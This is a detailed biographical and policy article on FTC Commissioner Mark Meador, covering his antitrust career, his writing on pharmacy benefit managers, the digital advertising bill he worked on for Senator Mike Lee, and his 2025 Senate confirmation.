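# Mark Meador: antitrust lawyer, Senate counsel and Federal Trade Commissioner

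## Who is Mark Meador, and how did he become an antitrust lawyer?

Mark R. Meador is an American antitrust lawyer and a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces civil antitrust and consumer protection law. He took office on 16 April 2025, according to his official FTC biography, and his term runs until September 2031. He first joined the agency as a staff attorney in 2011. In between, he worked for the Justice Department, for Senator Mike Lee of Utah, and for law firms on both sides of antitrust disputes.

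### The agency and the office

Congress created the FTC in 1914 in response to the industrial trusts of the late nineteenth century. At his confirmation hearing before the Senate Commerce Committee, Meador spoke of the agency's "twin missions" of stopping unfair methods of competition and protecting consumers (the published hearing, *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), is named after the other nominee who appeared that day). Both missions rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's competition lawyers examine mergers and the conduct of powerful firms, and its consumer protection lawyers pursue fraud, false advertising and misuse of personal data.

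The FTC shares the antitrust half of this work with the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division. Either can challenge a merger or a monopoly in a civil case, but only the Antitrust Division can prosecute antitrust crimes such as price-fixing. To avoid duplicate investigations, the two agencies agree on which will take each matter, usually the one that knows the industry better. Matters involving drug makers and hospitals have mostly gone to the FTC, and those involving airlines to the Antitrust Division.

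Up to five commissioners lead the FTC. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and each seat carries a seven-year term. No more than three may come from one party, so a full commission has at least two members from outside the majority who can publish dissents. Since November 2025, the commission's only members have been Meador and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, both Republicans.

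In the FTC Act, Congress also allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey, a commissioner whose views on policy differed from his own. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court sided with the estate and held that Congress could bar presidents from firing FTC commissioners without cause, because it had designed the commission as an expert body outside the president's direct control. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which examined Meador, told him in a written question that the protection had left commissioners free to vote their conscience (*Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025). The precedent still stood when Meador took his seat,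 but the Supreme Court ended it in 2026.

### From philosophy to antitrust

Meador earned a philosophy degree from the University of Chicago in 2007 and a law degree from the University of Houston in May 2011. These dates, like most of what is public about his early career, come from the questionnaire he completed for the Senate Commerce Committee as a nominee (2025). He worked as a legal assistant at a law firm from 2005 to January 2008, partly while he was an undergraduate. He started law school at Houston later in 2008, and a class there drew him to antitrust.

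Meador got his first antitrust job before he graduated, as a law clerk in the antitrust section of the Texas attorney general's office from June to November 2010. State attorneys general enforce their states' antitrust laws and can sue under the federal ones, so the office does much of the same work as the FTC and the Antitrust Division, on a smaller scale. In his final year he was editor-in-chief of the *Houston Business and Tax Law Journal*. He had joined the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, in 2008, and was vice president of its student chapter at Houston.

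### The 2011 article on pharmacy benefit managers

While still a student he published a long article on the business of prescription drugs in the *Annals of Health Law*, a journal at Loyola University Chicago. Meador (2011), in *Squeezing the Middleman*, called for federal regulation of pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), the companies that negotiate drug prices and run drug coverage for insurers and employers. (His Senate questionnaire places the article in volume 21 of the journal; it is in volume 20.)

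The employer or insurer, which Meador calls the plan sponsor, hires a PBM to run its drug plan. The PBM negotiates with pharmacies over payment for each prescription and with manufacturers over rebates. These parties do not see each other's bills. PBMs once earned most of their money from fees, but by the time Meador wrote, they earned much of it from differences between prices. For generic drugs, a PBM kept more than one list of maximum prices and could pay pharmacies from a low list while charging the plan sponsor from a high one.

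Suppose a PBM pays a pharmacy $12 for a month's supply of a generic drug and bills the employer $20. The PBM keeps the $8 difference, called the spread. On 10,000 such prescriptions it would keep $80,000. The pharmacist knows only the $12 and the employer only the $20, so neither can tell what the PBM's service costs. Meador adds that a PBM under pressure to hand over more of its rebates can make up the loss by raising prices on the high list.

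Rebates on brand-name drugs create a different conflict. Manufacturers pay them to PBMs for raising a drug's market share, which PBMs can do because they design the formulary, the list that sets which drugs a plan covers and what patients pay for each. In Meador's example, drug A costs $50 and the PBM keeps $5 of the rebate, while drug B costs $100 and the PBM keeps $6. The PBM makes a dollar more by promoting drug B, but the plan sponsor faces a price twice as high. Many PBMs also owned mail-order pharmacies, so they competed with the pharmacies whose payments they set.

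His evidence that this did harm comes largely from lawsuits. Three companies, Caremark, Medco and Express Scripts, handled about 41 percent of prescriptions in early 2009, and all three had settled claims by governments. Medco agreed in 2006 to pay the federal government $155 million over allegations that included taking kickbacks from manufacturers and switching patients' drugs without their consent. AdvancePCS, a PBM that Caremark had already bought, agreed to pay $137.5 million in 2005. In 2008 Caremark settled for $41 million and Express Scripts for $9.5 million with the attorneys general of 28 states and the District of Columbia.

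Meador concedes that these were allegations and settlements, and that a company may sensibly settle to avoid a trial. The article is weakest where he still infers from the breadth of the criticism that the claims were probably true. He writes that the concern reached well beyond parties with money at stake, but the evidence he calls "perhaps most damning" came from the National Community Pharmacists Association, a trade body for independent pharmacies.

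Meador argues more carefully for regulation, ruling out the alternatives before concluding that "when abuse is systemic, it is the place of regulation, not litigation." He doubts that better-informed employers would bargain harder, because even large buyers with consultants had struggled, and a survey he cites found that 52.3 percent of employers already believed their financial relationship with their PBM was transparent. Lawsuits come after the harm, and the conduct rules in the settlements lapsed after five years. The federal statutes against kickbacks and false claims apply only to business with the government. State laws were vulnerable because ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, can override them. Courts had split on this: a federal appeals court upheld Maine's law on PBMs, while a trial court in Washington found that ERISA displaced a similar one in the District of Columbia.

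He wanted Congress to write the rules directly into law:

- PBMs would pay pharmacies at a statutory rate tied to a published price index, and would pay their own mail-order pharmacies and competing ones alike.
- For each drug they would use a single price list with pharmacies and plan sponsors, which would abolish the spread.
- They would pass every manufacturer's rebate on to the plan sponsor, and the law would cap rebates or eliminate them.
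- They could suggest a different drug to a doctor only if the change saved money and posed no risk to health.

Meador did not want a new federal agency, so he proposed that state pharmacy boards and insurance departments handle decisions that required discretion. He proposed a good deal of price control for a Federalist Society officer and went further than most of the reformers he surveyed. Many of them relied on disclosure, but he thought PBMs would respond by hiding the same profits somewhere else.

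Economists have since contested the premise. Danzon (2015), in *Pharmacy Benefit Management*, notes that the United States relies on PBMs to control drug costs, whereas most other countries regulate prices. She warns that reporting requirements for PBMs may be counterproductive and may help their competitors more than their customers. The warning has some force against Meador, because the pharmacists' association drafted the model law he admired most. It applies less directly to his other proposals, since a ban on the spread is not a reporting rule. Some analysts also defend the spread. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, they argue that spreads tend to be larger on generics than on brand-name drugs, giving PBMs a reason to favour generics, which usually cost the plan less. Meador had noticed the same effect and treated it as an exception to his account of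 rebates. Neither side's argument settles how much of the saving from a generic reaches the employer, which depends on the size of a spread the employer cannot see.

### Staff attorney at the FTC

The article also criticized the FTC. In 2003, Congress had ordered the agency to study whether PBMs that owned mail-order pharmacies had a conflict of interest, and the agency had concluded that the fears were unfounded. Meador objected that it had examined only whether plan sponsors paid too much, and had ignored harm to consumers and low payments to independent pharmacies. He wrote that the FTC tended to turn "a lazy eye" to possible problems of competition and market power involving PBMs. He joined the FTC's Health Care Division in October 2011, five months after he graduated.

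That division is part of the Bureau of Competition, the FTC's antitrust arm, and it investigates anticompetitive conduct by drug companies and other health care businesses. Meador told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had "spearheaded investigations into complex health care markets" there, without naming any. McDowell and Gorecki (2025), two lawyers at the firm Kelley Drye, gave more detail in *Mark Meador Confirmed as Newest Republican FTC Commissioner*. They wrote that he led investigations and took part in the FTC's efforts against two tactics that drug makers use to protect a brand-name product from cheaper copies.

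In a pay-for-delay agreement, the owner of a brand-name drug settles a patent lawsuit by paying the generic manufacturer that challenged the patent to stay off the market for some years. Both companies profit, because a monopoly earns more than the two would earn by competing, and patients and insurers bear the cost. In 2013, while Meador was on the staff, the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that such settlements can violate antitrust law.

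The other tactic is product hopping. Shortly before a generic enters the market, the brand's owner moves patients to a slightly altered version of its drug, such as a capsule in place of a tablet, with new patent protection. Pharmacists can usually substitute a generic only for the version it copies, so few prescriptions are left for the new competitor. These cases are hard for enforcers because a new version may be a real improvement, and antitrust law does not normally punish a company for launching one.

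McDowell and Gorecki do not name the companies that Meador investigated or give the outcomes. His part in this work is credible, but it is impossible to measure without those details. This is common for junior government lawyers, because their investigations are confidential and often end without a lawsuit.

### Paul, Weiss and the Antitrust Division

In July 2016 Meador left government for private practice. After a few weeks at Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, he moved in August to Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, where he was an associate until July 2019. In his questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he refers to "a large defense-oriented firm" and to defending companies under investigation by the FTC and the Justice Department. The one assignment on record, for an unnamed client, is from 2018, when he was the senior associate in charge of answering a "second request".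 Companies planning a large merger must notify both agencies in advance, and if either has doubts, it can demand many more documents and much more data before the deal may close. Answering can take a whole team of lawyers, and Meador supervised the junior ones. He also says he wrote the United States chapters in the 2017 and 2018 editions of an international legal guide to dominant firms and to agreements between suppliers and their distributors.

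He returned to government in August 2019 as a trial attorney in the Antitrust Division's Transportation, Energy and Agriculture Section, which handles civil antitrust matters in industries such as airlines, railways, fuel and farm products. Meador told the committee that he played "a leading role" in efforts to protect competition in transportation, technology and financial technology. The section's title doesn't mention technology or financial technology, and he named no case in any of the three fields, so his own statement is the only support for this claim.

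### A corrected chronology

The FTC's short biography of Meador lists him in its Bureau of Competition, then in the Antitrust Division during the first Trump administration, then with Senator Lee. *UH Law Center Alumnus Mark R. Meador Appointed as FTC Commissioner* (2025), from his law school, the University of Houston Law Center, gives the same sequence. Both leave out two periods when he worked for Lee as a detailee, an employee whom one government body lends to another while he keeps his original post. Both times he went to the Antitrust Subcommittee, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on competition policy, antitrust and consumer rights. The table follows his Senate questionnaire, except for the last row and the end dates of the two jobs he still held when he completed it.

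| Dates | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June–November 2010 | Texas attorney general, Antitrust Section | Law clerk |
| January–June 2011 | Jones McClure Publishing | Legal editorial assistant |
| October 2011–July 2016 | FTC, Health Care Division | Attorney |
| August 2015–July 2016 | Senate Antitrust Subcommittee | Counsel, on detail from the FTC |
| July–August 2016 | Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft | Associate |
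| August 2016–July 2019 | Paul, Weiss | Associate |
| August 2019–December 2021 | Antitrust Division, Transportation, Energy and Agriculture Section | Trial attorney |
| July 2020–December 2021 | Senate Antitrust Subcommittee | Counsel, on detail from the Justice Department |
| January 2022–June 2023 | Office of Senator Mike Lee | Deputy chief counsel for antitrust and competition policy |
| July 2023–2025 | Kressin Meador Powers | Partner |
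| October 2023–2025 | Heritage Foundation, Tech Policy Center | Visiting fellow |
| Since April 2025 | FTC | Commissioner |

Meador spent the last year of his first FTC job on detail to the Senate. He had been a trial attorney at the Justice Department for about eleven months when his second detail began, and it lasted until he left the department. He was employed as an enforcement lawyer at the two agencies for about seven years, but excluding the details, he did that work for a little under five, mostly in health care.

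Lee's recollection supports the longer version. When he introduced Meador to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said that their work together began in 2015 and that Meador had served two stints in his office. That agrees with the questionnaire if the second detail and the staff job that followed it in January 2022 count as one stint.

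## What did he do for Senator Mike Lee and in private practice?

### Counsel to a senator

Meador spent about four years on Lee's antitrust work, first on his two details and then as deputy chief counsel from January 2022 to June 2023. Lee was the senior Republican on the Antitrust Subcommittee throughout, and chaired it until Democrats took control of the Senate in early 2021.

A senator's antitrust counsel turns policy aims into bill text, negotiates the wording with other senators' staff and looks for co-sponsors. Before a hearing, the counsel helps choose witnesses, briefs the senator and writes questions. The counsel also monitors the FTC and the Antitrust Division, mostly through letters, briefings and questions to their leaders. Senators cannot decide the agencies' cases, but they vote on the agencies' budgets and confirm their leaders, so the agencies have good reason to reply. Meador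 told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had helped draft and review bills, advised on oversight of both agencies and supervised teams of law clerks.

When Lee introduced Meador to the Senate Commerce Committee, he credited Meador with helping him prepare for more than 20 subcommittee hearings on mergers and anticompetitive conduct. Kressin Meador Powers, the law firm Meador joined next, says in its biography of him, *Mark Meador*, that he "oversaw" twenty-one such hearings. Lee's description is safer, because Democrats held the majority for most of this time and their chair, Amy Klobuchar, and her staff set the agenda.

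### The digital advertising bill

Commentators most often credit Meador with a bill that would have broken up Google's advertising business. The law firm Kelley Drye wrote in *Trump Announces Ferguson to Serve as FTC Chair* that he drafted it, while the libertarian magazine Reason wrote in *Mark Meador's Nomination to the Federal Trade Commission Is Bad News* (2024) that he "helped write" it. Reason's version fits better with his own account of assisting, and a bill with sponsors in both parties usually passes through several offices. He was Lee's deputy chief counsel when Lee introduced the bill in May 2022 and again in March 2023.

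The bill deals with the automated market for ads on websites and apps. When someone opens a page, an auction for its ad space takes place in a fraction of a second. The publisher offers the space through software called a supply-side platform, and advertisers bid through a demand-side platform. An ad exchange connects the two and runs the auction. When the Justice Department sued Google in January 2023, Attorney General Merrick Garland said the company controlled the technology that nearly every major website publisher used to sell ad space, the leading tool for buying it, and the largest exchange.

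If an advertiser would pay up to $5 to show an ad a thousand times and the publisher would accept $3, the advertiser's broker should push the price towards $3 and the publisher's broker should push it towards $5. A company that works for both cannot do both jobs properly. If it also owns the exchange, it earns a further fee by sending the sale there, even when a rival exchange would give its customers a better deal. *Lee Introduces Digital Advertising Act* (2022), from Sen. Mike Lee's office, quotes a Google employee who said it was as "if Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE".

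The cost of this conflict of interest is harder to estimate. Sen. Mike Lee's office put the "tax" on websites and advertisers at 40 percent or more in its summary of the 2023 bill, *Advertising Middlemen Endangering Rigorous Internet Competition Accountability (AMERICA) Act*, but did not show the calculation. Google said in response to the federal lawsuit that publishers keep about 70 percent of the revenue when they use its products and that its fees are below reported industry averages. Neither figure isolates the cost of the conflict, since part of any fee pays for running the auctions. The industry average is also a weak benchmark if Google's own prices help set it.

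Lee's answer was to ban the ownership structure. The latest text, the U.S. Senate's *AMERICA Act* (2025), applies the ban to any company with more than $20 billion a year in digital advertising revenue. Such a company could not:

- own an ad exchange if it also owned a brokerage on either side or sold ad space;
- own a supply-side and a demand-side brokerage together;
- own either kind of brokerage if it bought or sold ad space itself.

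Revenue here means the largest of several measures, including the total value of the ads a company handles. A broker that handled $25 billion of advertising and kept a tenth of it in fees would earn only $2.5 billion, but the ban would still apply. The 2022 text from Sen. Mike Lee's office set the same threshold.

Companies above $5 billion would have to act in their customers' best interests, seek the best available terms on each trade and give customers the records to verify that they had done so. Those allowed to stay on both sides of the market would need internal firewalls. Lee's staff modelled these duties on the rules for electronic trading in finance. Dina Srinivasan, a researcher at Yale, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that ad exchanges operate much like stock exchanges but without the rules that Congress enforces on Wall Street, according to TechTarget's *New bill aims to break up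 digital advertising market*.

Gallaher (2026), in *Google Ad Tech Remedies Show Need for Legislation*, reads the ban as letting Google keep either its exchange, its supply-side platform or its demand-side platforms. The ban's text looks stricter, because a large seller of ad space could not own an exchange or broker ads for others, and Google sells its own ad space, on YouTube for example.

### Sponsors, opponents and the bill's fate

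Klobuchar and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, joined the bill at the start. Lee told reporters that the 2023 version, renamed the AMERICA Act, was "functionally identical" to the first, according to Marketing Brew's *Senators introduce a new bill aimed at big ad tech* (2023). It had many more supporters, however, and its eleven sponsors included Elizabeth Warren on the left and JD Vance, Josh Hawley and Marco Rubio on the right (*The AMERICA Act*, Sen. Mike Lee's office, 2023). When Lee reintroduced it in March 2025, after Meador had left his staff, it had six sponsors, of whom two were Republicans, down from eight in 2023.

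The advertising industry objected that a break-up would raise costs. At the time of a subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Lartease Tiffith of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, said the bill would hurt millions of small businesses by making the market "more inefficient, costly and fragmented", according to MediaPost's *Lawmaker Touts Bill To Break Up Google's And Meta's Ad Businesses* (2023). Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, a technology trade association, called structural intervention "a blunt instrument" and said the bill would weaken the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust cases should be judged by their effect on consumers.

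The sponsors replied that small businesses were already paying too much. Lee described the lack of competition as a tax on thousands of companies and, through them, on their customers, and Senator Lindsey Graham expected the bill to save both groups money. Lee's office also said industry experts had confirmed that smaller ad companies could bear the cost of compliance. The argument about prices depends on how the savings from more competition compare with the cost of splitting up an integrated system, and neither side published an estimate comparing the two.

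Congress has not settled it either. ProPublica's *Competition and Transparency in Digital Advertising Act* records no action on the 2022 bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee, and BillTrack50 lists the same last step for the 2023 bill. The 2025 bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AMERICA Act*, and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

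In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google's ad technology business was an illegal monopoly, which supports the sponsors' diagnosis. In September 2026 she declined to break it up, as ABC News reported in *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She wrote that a break-up was "neither realistic nor needed". She instead ordered Google to share real-time bids with rival publisher tools and to stop requiring publishers that use its ad server to use its exchange. Gallaher, who works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that backed the 2022 bill, objects that Google still owns both the server and the exchange and so still gains by favouring itself. He points out that French regulators fined Google in 2024 for breaking four of seven commitments it had made two years earlier.

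Brinkema's ruling weakens the practical case for the bill but does not eliminate it. While a judge has to decide what will repair a proven violation, Congress can forbid a conflict of interest before anyone proves it has caused harm, as Congress has done in finance.

### The venue law and the One Agency Act

Two other proposals from Lee's side of the subcommittee concern how the United States divides antitrust enforcement. The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act became law in 2022. When related lawsuits are pending in several federal courts, a panel of judges can send them to a single court for the stages before trial. Antitrust suits brought by the federal government were already exempt, and the act extended the exemption to state attorneys general, who can now keep their cases in the court they chose. The panel had earlier sent Texas's advertising case against Google to New York, and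 the case returned to Texas in 2023.

Kressin Meador Powers credited Meador with "a pivotal role" in preparing and reviewing this law and another from 2022, the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, which raised filing fees for the largest mergers and lowered them for smaller ones. The firm was advertising its own partner, but he did speak about the venue bill on an American Bar Association panel in July 2022, so he was at least working on the subject.

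He has a much weaker connection to the One Agency Act, Lee's bill to move the FTC's antitrust work to the Justice Department. The law firm BCLP noted in *Mark Meador's Confirmation Unlikely to Lead to Major Changes at the FTC* (2025) that he was advising Lee's staff when Lee first introduced the bill in 2020. That timing is not evidence that he wrote the bill or agreed with it.

### Kressin Meador Powers

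In July 2023 Meador became a partner at Kressin Law Group, a small Washington firm, which added his name to its own. Brandon Kressin had founded the firm in 2021, according to Kressin Meador Powers' *Brandon Kressin*, after the dissolution of an earlier practice he had helped set up with Jonathan Kanter, who later ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden. PYMNTS, a trade news site, later mistakenly called Meador a co-founder of Kressin's firm. A third partner joined in April 2024, as DeRosa (2024) reported in *Ex-DOJ Antitrust Atty Joins Kressin Meador As Name Partner*, and the firm became Kressin Meador Powers.

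The practice specialised in what Meador called "offense-oriented antitrust", acting for businesses that believe a competitor, supplier or customer has broken the law. Most large antitrust practices defend companies instead. A business with such a complaint can sue or try to persuade the government to investigate. An investigation costs the complainant much less than a lawsuit, and the government can compel the other side to hand over documents. Meador told the Senate Commerce Committee that his work typically involved meeting federal or state enforcers to share a client's concerns and ask for an investigation or a lawsuit. Lee told the same committee that Meador's years at both agencies had been "a tremendous benefit to him and his clients".

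The firm listed his clients' industries, among them agriculture, health care, technology, insurance, groceries, telecommunications and journalism, but not their names. Meador told the committee that victims in antitrust cases are "extremely vulnerable to retaliation" and that the District of Columbia Bar's professional rules prohibited him from identifying his clients. Retaliation is a serious concern, since a small supplier may depend on the company it complains about. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which investigations he tried to start, or against whom. He did name one client, the National Grocers Association, and PYMNTS reported another, Rumble, a video platform popular with conservatives that competes with Google's YouTube.

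The firm's biography also says he played a key role in the Antitrust Division's successful challenge to Visa's purchase of Plaid, a financial technology company. His Senate questionnaire had not named any cases from his time at the division. The division sued in November 2020, about four months after his second Senate detail began, so his part was probably in the investigation before the lawsuit.

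### The Heritage fellowship and the articles of 2024

From October 2023 Meador was also a visiting fellow at the Tech Policy Center of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation. Heritage called his arrival "a significant milestone" in its efforts to hold large technology companies accountable. The magazine Reason quoted that statement with disapproval, partly because Meador treated the free market as a means to human flourishing and not as an end in itself. In 2024 he published five articles, two of them with co-authors, on four subjects.

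**Live Nation and Ticketmaster.** Live Nation promotes concerts and controls many venues, and it has owned Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, since a 2010 merger. In a January 2024 article for the *Daily Caller*, Meador called for the company to be broken up. Four months later, the Justice Department and a group of states sued for a break-up, on the theory that a venue that chose another ticket seller risked losing Live Nation's tours. In July, Meador attacked Ticketmaster's "abuse of monopoly power" in the headline of a second article, for *Sportico*, a sports business publication.

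The Justice Department itself has since made the best argument against a break-up. It settled with Live Nation in the middle of the 2026 trial and let the company keep Ticketmaster. The department told the judge that the deal would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. Speed is an advantage, because appeals against a break-up could last for years. But the department had also relied on conditions when it allowed the 2010 merger, and in 2019 it accused Live Nation of violating them.

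The states continued the case without the department, and a jury found against Live Nation in April 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Decades in the Making'*, 2026). A bipartisan group of attorneys general still wants a break-up and has asked to see how the department negotiated its settlement (Law360, *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*). *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) lists the states' break-up trial among the company's 2027 cases. The verdict supports Meador's view that Live Nation's power was unlawful, but the remedy he wanted is still undecided.

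Meador disclosed that he was president of the Fan Fairness Coalition in 2023 and 2024. He listed the post among his memberships but did not describe the group's work or funding. Nothing in his disclosure connects the group with the two articles.

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits when suppliers can charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods. Suppose a manufacturer sells cereal to a national chain for $2.00 a box and to an independent grocer for $2.50. If delivering to the chain by the truckload saves 20 cents a box, the law allows that much of the discount. The other 30 cents may be illegal if it harms competition and the manufacturer has no other defence, such as matching a rival's offer. By 2024 the FTC had not brought a case under the Act for more than twenty years. Meador called this lawless in a July 2024 post on the Federalist Society's blog. He accused both agencies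 of "a deliberate policy of non-enforcement" and urged them to sue where price discrimination harms consumers.

Reason replied that discounts for large orders reflect real savings and benefit shoppers, as the popularity of wholesale clubs such as Costco shows. Meador can answer that the law already exempts discounts that match a difference in cost. It is harder for him to answer the objection that the manufacturer can comply by charging the chain $2.50. The chain's customers may then pay more, and the grocer's customers gain nothing. Limiting enforcement to cases of consumer harm would avoid that outcome, but it would narrow a law that Congress wrote largely to protect small shops. That would be hard to reconcile with his charge that the agencies were lawless to disregard what Congress wrote.

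His work for the National Grocers Association, which represents independent grocers, included advising on model legislation to protect competition in their industry. He gave no dates for it, and no source says that the association had any part in the article.

**TikTok.** In March 2024 the House passed a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Two weeks later, Meador and Joel Thayer, whose organisation, the Digital Progress Institute, had endorsed Lee's advertising bill, argued in *The Hill* that the TikTok bill was constitutional. Opponents said it violated the free speech of TikTok and its users. Supporters said it regulated foreign control of the app and left Americans free to say what they liked. President Biden signed it in April, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025, accepting the government's concern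 about China's access to Americans' data.

**Children online.** In August 2024, Meador and Annie Chestnut Tutor urged Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act in an article for Heritage titled *Don't Let Empty Objections Stop the Kids Online Safety Act*. The bill would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use, and let the FTC enforce that duty. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid liability. That objection has some merit, because "reasonable care" doesn't make clear what a platform may show. The Senate had passed the bill 91 to 3 a week before the article appeared, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

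## How was he nominated and confirmed, and what did he tell the Senate?

### From announcement to hearing

President-elect Donald Trump announced on 10 December 2024 that he would nominate Meador, according to Wikipedia's article on Meador. The seat belonged to Lina Khan, the Democrat who chaired the FTC under President Biden. She resigned on 31 January, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Confirms Meador for GOP FTC Seat Amid Furor Over Democrats Firings* (2025).

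| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Trump announces his choice |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump formally nominates Meador |
| 25 February 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee holds its hearing |
| 12 March 2025 | The committee approves him, 20 to 8 |
| 18 March 2025 | Trump dismisses the FTC's two Democratic commissioners |
| 10 April 2025 | The Senate confirms him, 50 to 46 |
| 16 April 2025 | Meador takes the oath |
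| 25 September 2031 | His term ends |

The Senate confirmed Meador on 10 April, according to the FTC (2025) and the Congressional Record, though Wikipedia gives 11 April. The seven-year term had begun in September 2024, so he will serve a little under six and a half years if he stays to the end.

Before the hearing, Meador agreed to leave his law firm, Kressin Meador Powers, and give up his interest in its contingency cases, in which lawyers collect a fee only if the client wins. In exchange, the firm would pay him a sum fixed before he entered government, along with his share of its earnings up to his departure. It would also remove his name from its own. An FTC case against a company can make a private lawsuit against the same company more valuable, but because the sum was fixed, Meador could no longer profit from that. For conflicts involving former clients, most of whose names are confidential,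 he relied on a separate agreement with the FTC's ethics official.

Meador shared the hearing, which lasted just over two hours, with Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run the White House science office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, Meador said in his opening statement that many Americans felt concentrated economic power had replaced honest competition. He wanted the free market to be "our servant, not our master". Asked for his priorities, he named affordable housing, energy, health care and food. He had been harsher about Khan's FTC in his questionnaire, describing a staff "demoralized by four years of mismanagement" and a business community that had lost trust in the agency after leaks and politicised cases.

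He made few promises about particular cases. Amy Klobuchar asked him to continue the FTC's lawsuits against Meta, Amazon and John Deere, and he replied that he shared the agency's concerns but could not commit to any specific action. Nominees ordinarily avoid such commitments, because promising a vote against a company gives it grounds to demand their recusal. Jerry Moran, a Republican, asked him to revive the consumer welfare standard as the agency's guiding principle. Meador answered in writing that "the welfare of consumers" must be the "north star" of enforcement. This came close to agreeing, but left him free to define welfare more broadly than the standard's usual defenders do.

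### Independence from the president

Five Democrats used their time at the hearing to ask about the FTC's independence, because the administration had just challenged it. On 12 February 2025, the acting solicitor general, Sarah Harris, wrote to Senator Dick Durbin that the Department of Justice considered the commissioners' protection from dismissal unconstitutional and would stop defending it (*Restrictions on the Removal of Certain Principal Officers of the United States*). The department also signalled that it would ask the Supreme Court to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind that protection. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, publicly agreed two days later, according to Steptoe's *Constitutionality of FTC's Structure Faces Greatest Threat Yet*. On 18 February, Trump signed an executive order that asserted presidential control over independent agencies.

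Ben Ray Luján had sent Meador the precedent, the letter and Ferguson's statement the night before the hearing, and asked whether he agreed with Harris. Meador declined to judge the legal question because the FTC was in litigation over it. He cited Justice Elena Kagan's scholarly observation that presidential control of agencies increases democratic accountability. He said voters had asked for more accountability in November, and he would serve them by "advancing the agenda of the President that they elect".

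Kagan was a shrewd choice because she is one of the Supreme Court's liberals. However, her 2001 article on the subject accepted that Congress could shield independent agencies from presidential direction. The article supports Meador's general point about accountability, but not the claim that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional.

Luján then asked whether it was appropriate for Ferguson to comment on the same litigation. Meador deferred to Ferguson but said the FTC's lawyers would probably advise a sitting commissioner to stay silent too, which Luján took as his answer. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said that he himself was free to comment and that the Court had decided *Humphrey's Executor* wrongly.

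Tammy Duckworth pressed Meador hardest, asking him repeatedly whether he would carry out an illegal order from the president. Each time he replied that he would enforce the law, adding "without fear or favor". When Maria Cantwell put the question again in writing, he answered, "I do not believe that such a situation would actually occur", and added that he would uphold his oath to defend the Constitution. Cantwell also asked whether a president should ever fire a commissioner for issuing a dissent, and Meador said he would defer to the president on personnel matters.

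Meador told Andy Kim that consensus among commissioners had always made the FTC's cases stronger. Klobuchar asked whether the agency should concentrate on protecting consumers "without concern for political pressures from the White House". He said yes, with the caveat that the FTC enforces about 80 statutes. That answer is hard to reconcile with his promise to advance the president's agenda, except where the agenda and the law agree. He never said which would prevail if they conflicted, although his oath implies the law would.

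He was also deferential about the agency's future. Klobuchar asked in writing whether he would oppose moving the FTC's antitrust work to the Justice Department, as Mike Lee's One Agency Act would do, and whether that would need legislation. Meador said only that he would defer to Congress and the president. But when Edward Markey asked about Ferguson's new rule barring the FTC's political appointees from taking part in the American Bar Association, Meador said he agreed with the rule and would leave the association, where he had recently been vice-chair of a committee.

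### Platforms, employment contracts, drug prices and children

Five days before the hearing, Ferguson had opened a public inquiry into what he called censorship by technology platforms. Cruz asked Meador whether the FTC had enough tools to deal with it. He also called such censorship the greatest single threat to free speech and fair elections, and asked whether Meador agreed. Meador said "I do" and went on to talk about the agency's tools.

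Markey objected that Meador had told him privately the day before that he needed to learn more and would follow the facts. Meador replied that he shared the concern about how platforms moderate content, but that whether any particular decision broke the FTC Act was a separate question, which he would not prejudge. That distinction is legally sound but does not fully answer Markey's objection, because Cruz's statement was a factual conclusion about the scale of the problem, and Meador did not withdraw his agreement with it. However, Cruz had asked two things, and Meador had elaborated only on the tools.

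The senators disagreed about whether the censorship had happened. Markey cited a 2024 study which found that Twitter had suspended conservatives more often, but that they had also been more likely to share misinformation. Eric Schmitt, who had followed a lawsuit over federal pressure on platforms as Missouri's attorney general, called the denial "total nonsense". Meador gave Schmitt two legal theories the FTC might use. Platforms that agree with one another on moderation standards could violate antitrust law, and a platform that breaks the promises in its terms of service could be deceiving its users. When Markey asked him to accept a staff finding of no violation, Meador promised only to examine the staff's evidence and recommendations closely.

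There was more agreement about noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival of their employer. Khan's FTC had tried to ban most of them by rule, and courts had blocked the ban. Todd Young, a Republican, thought Khan had acted illegally but was right about the harm. Meador agreed that employers had "overused and abused" noncompetes. He would not comment on the rule, but he suggested that the FTC bring individual antitrust cases instead. The FTC has clearer legal authority to bring such cases than it had to issue the rule, but each case binds only the employer involved.

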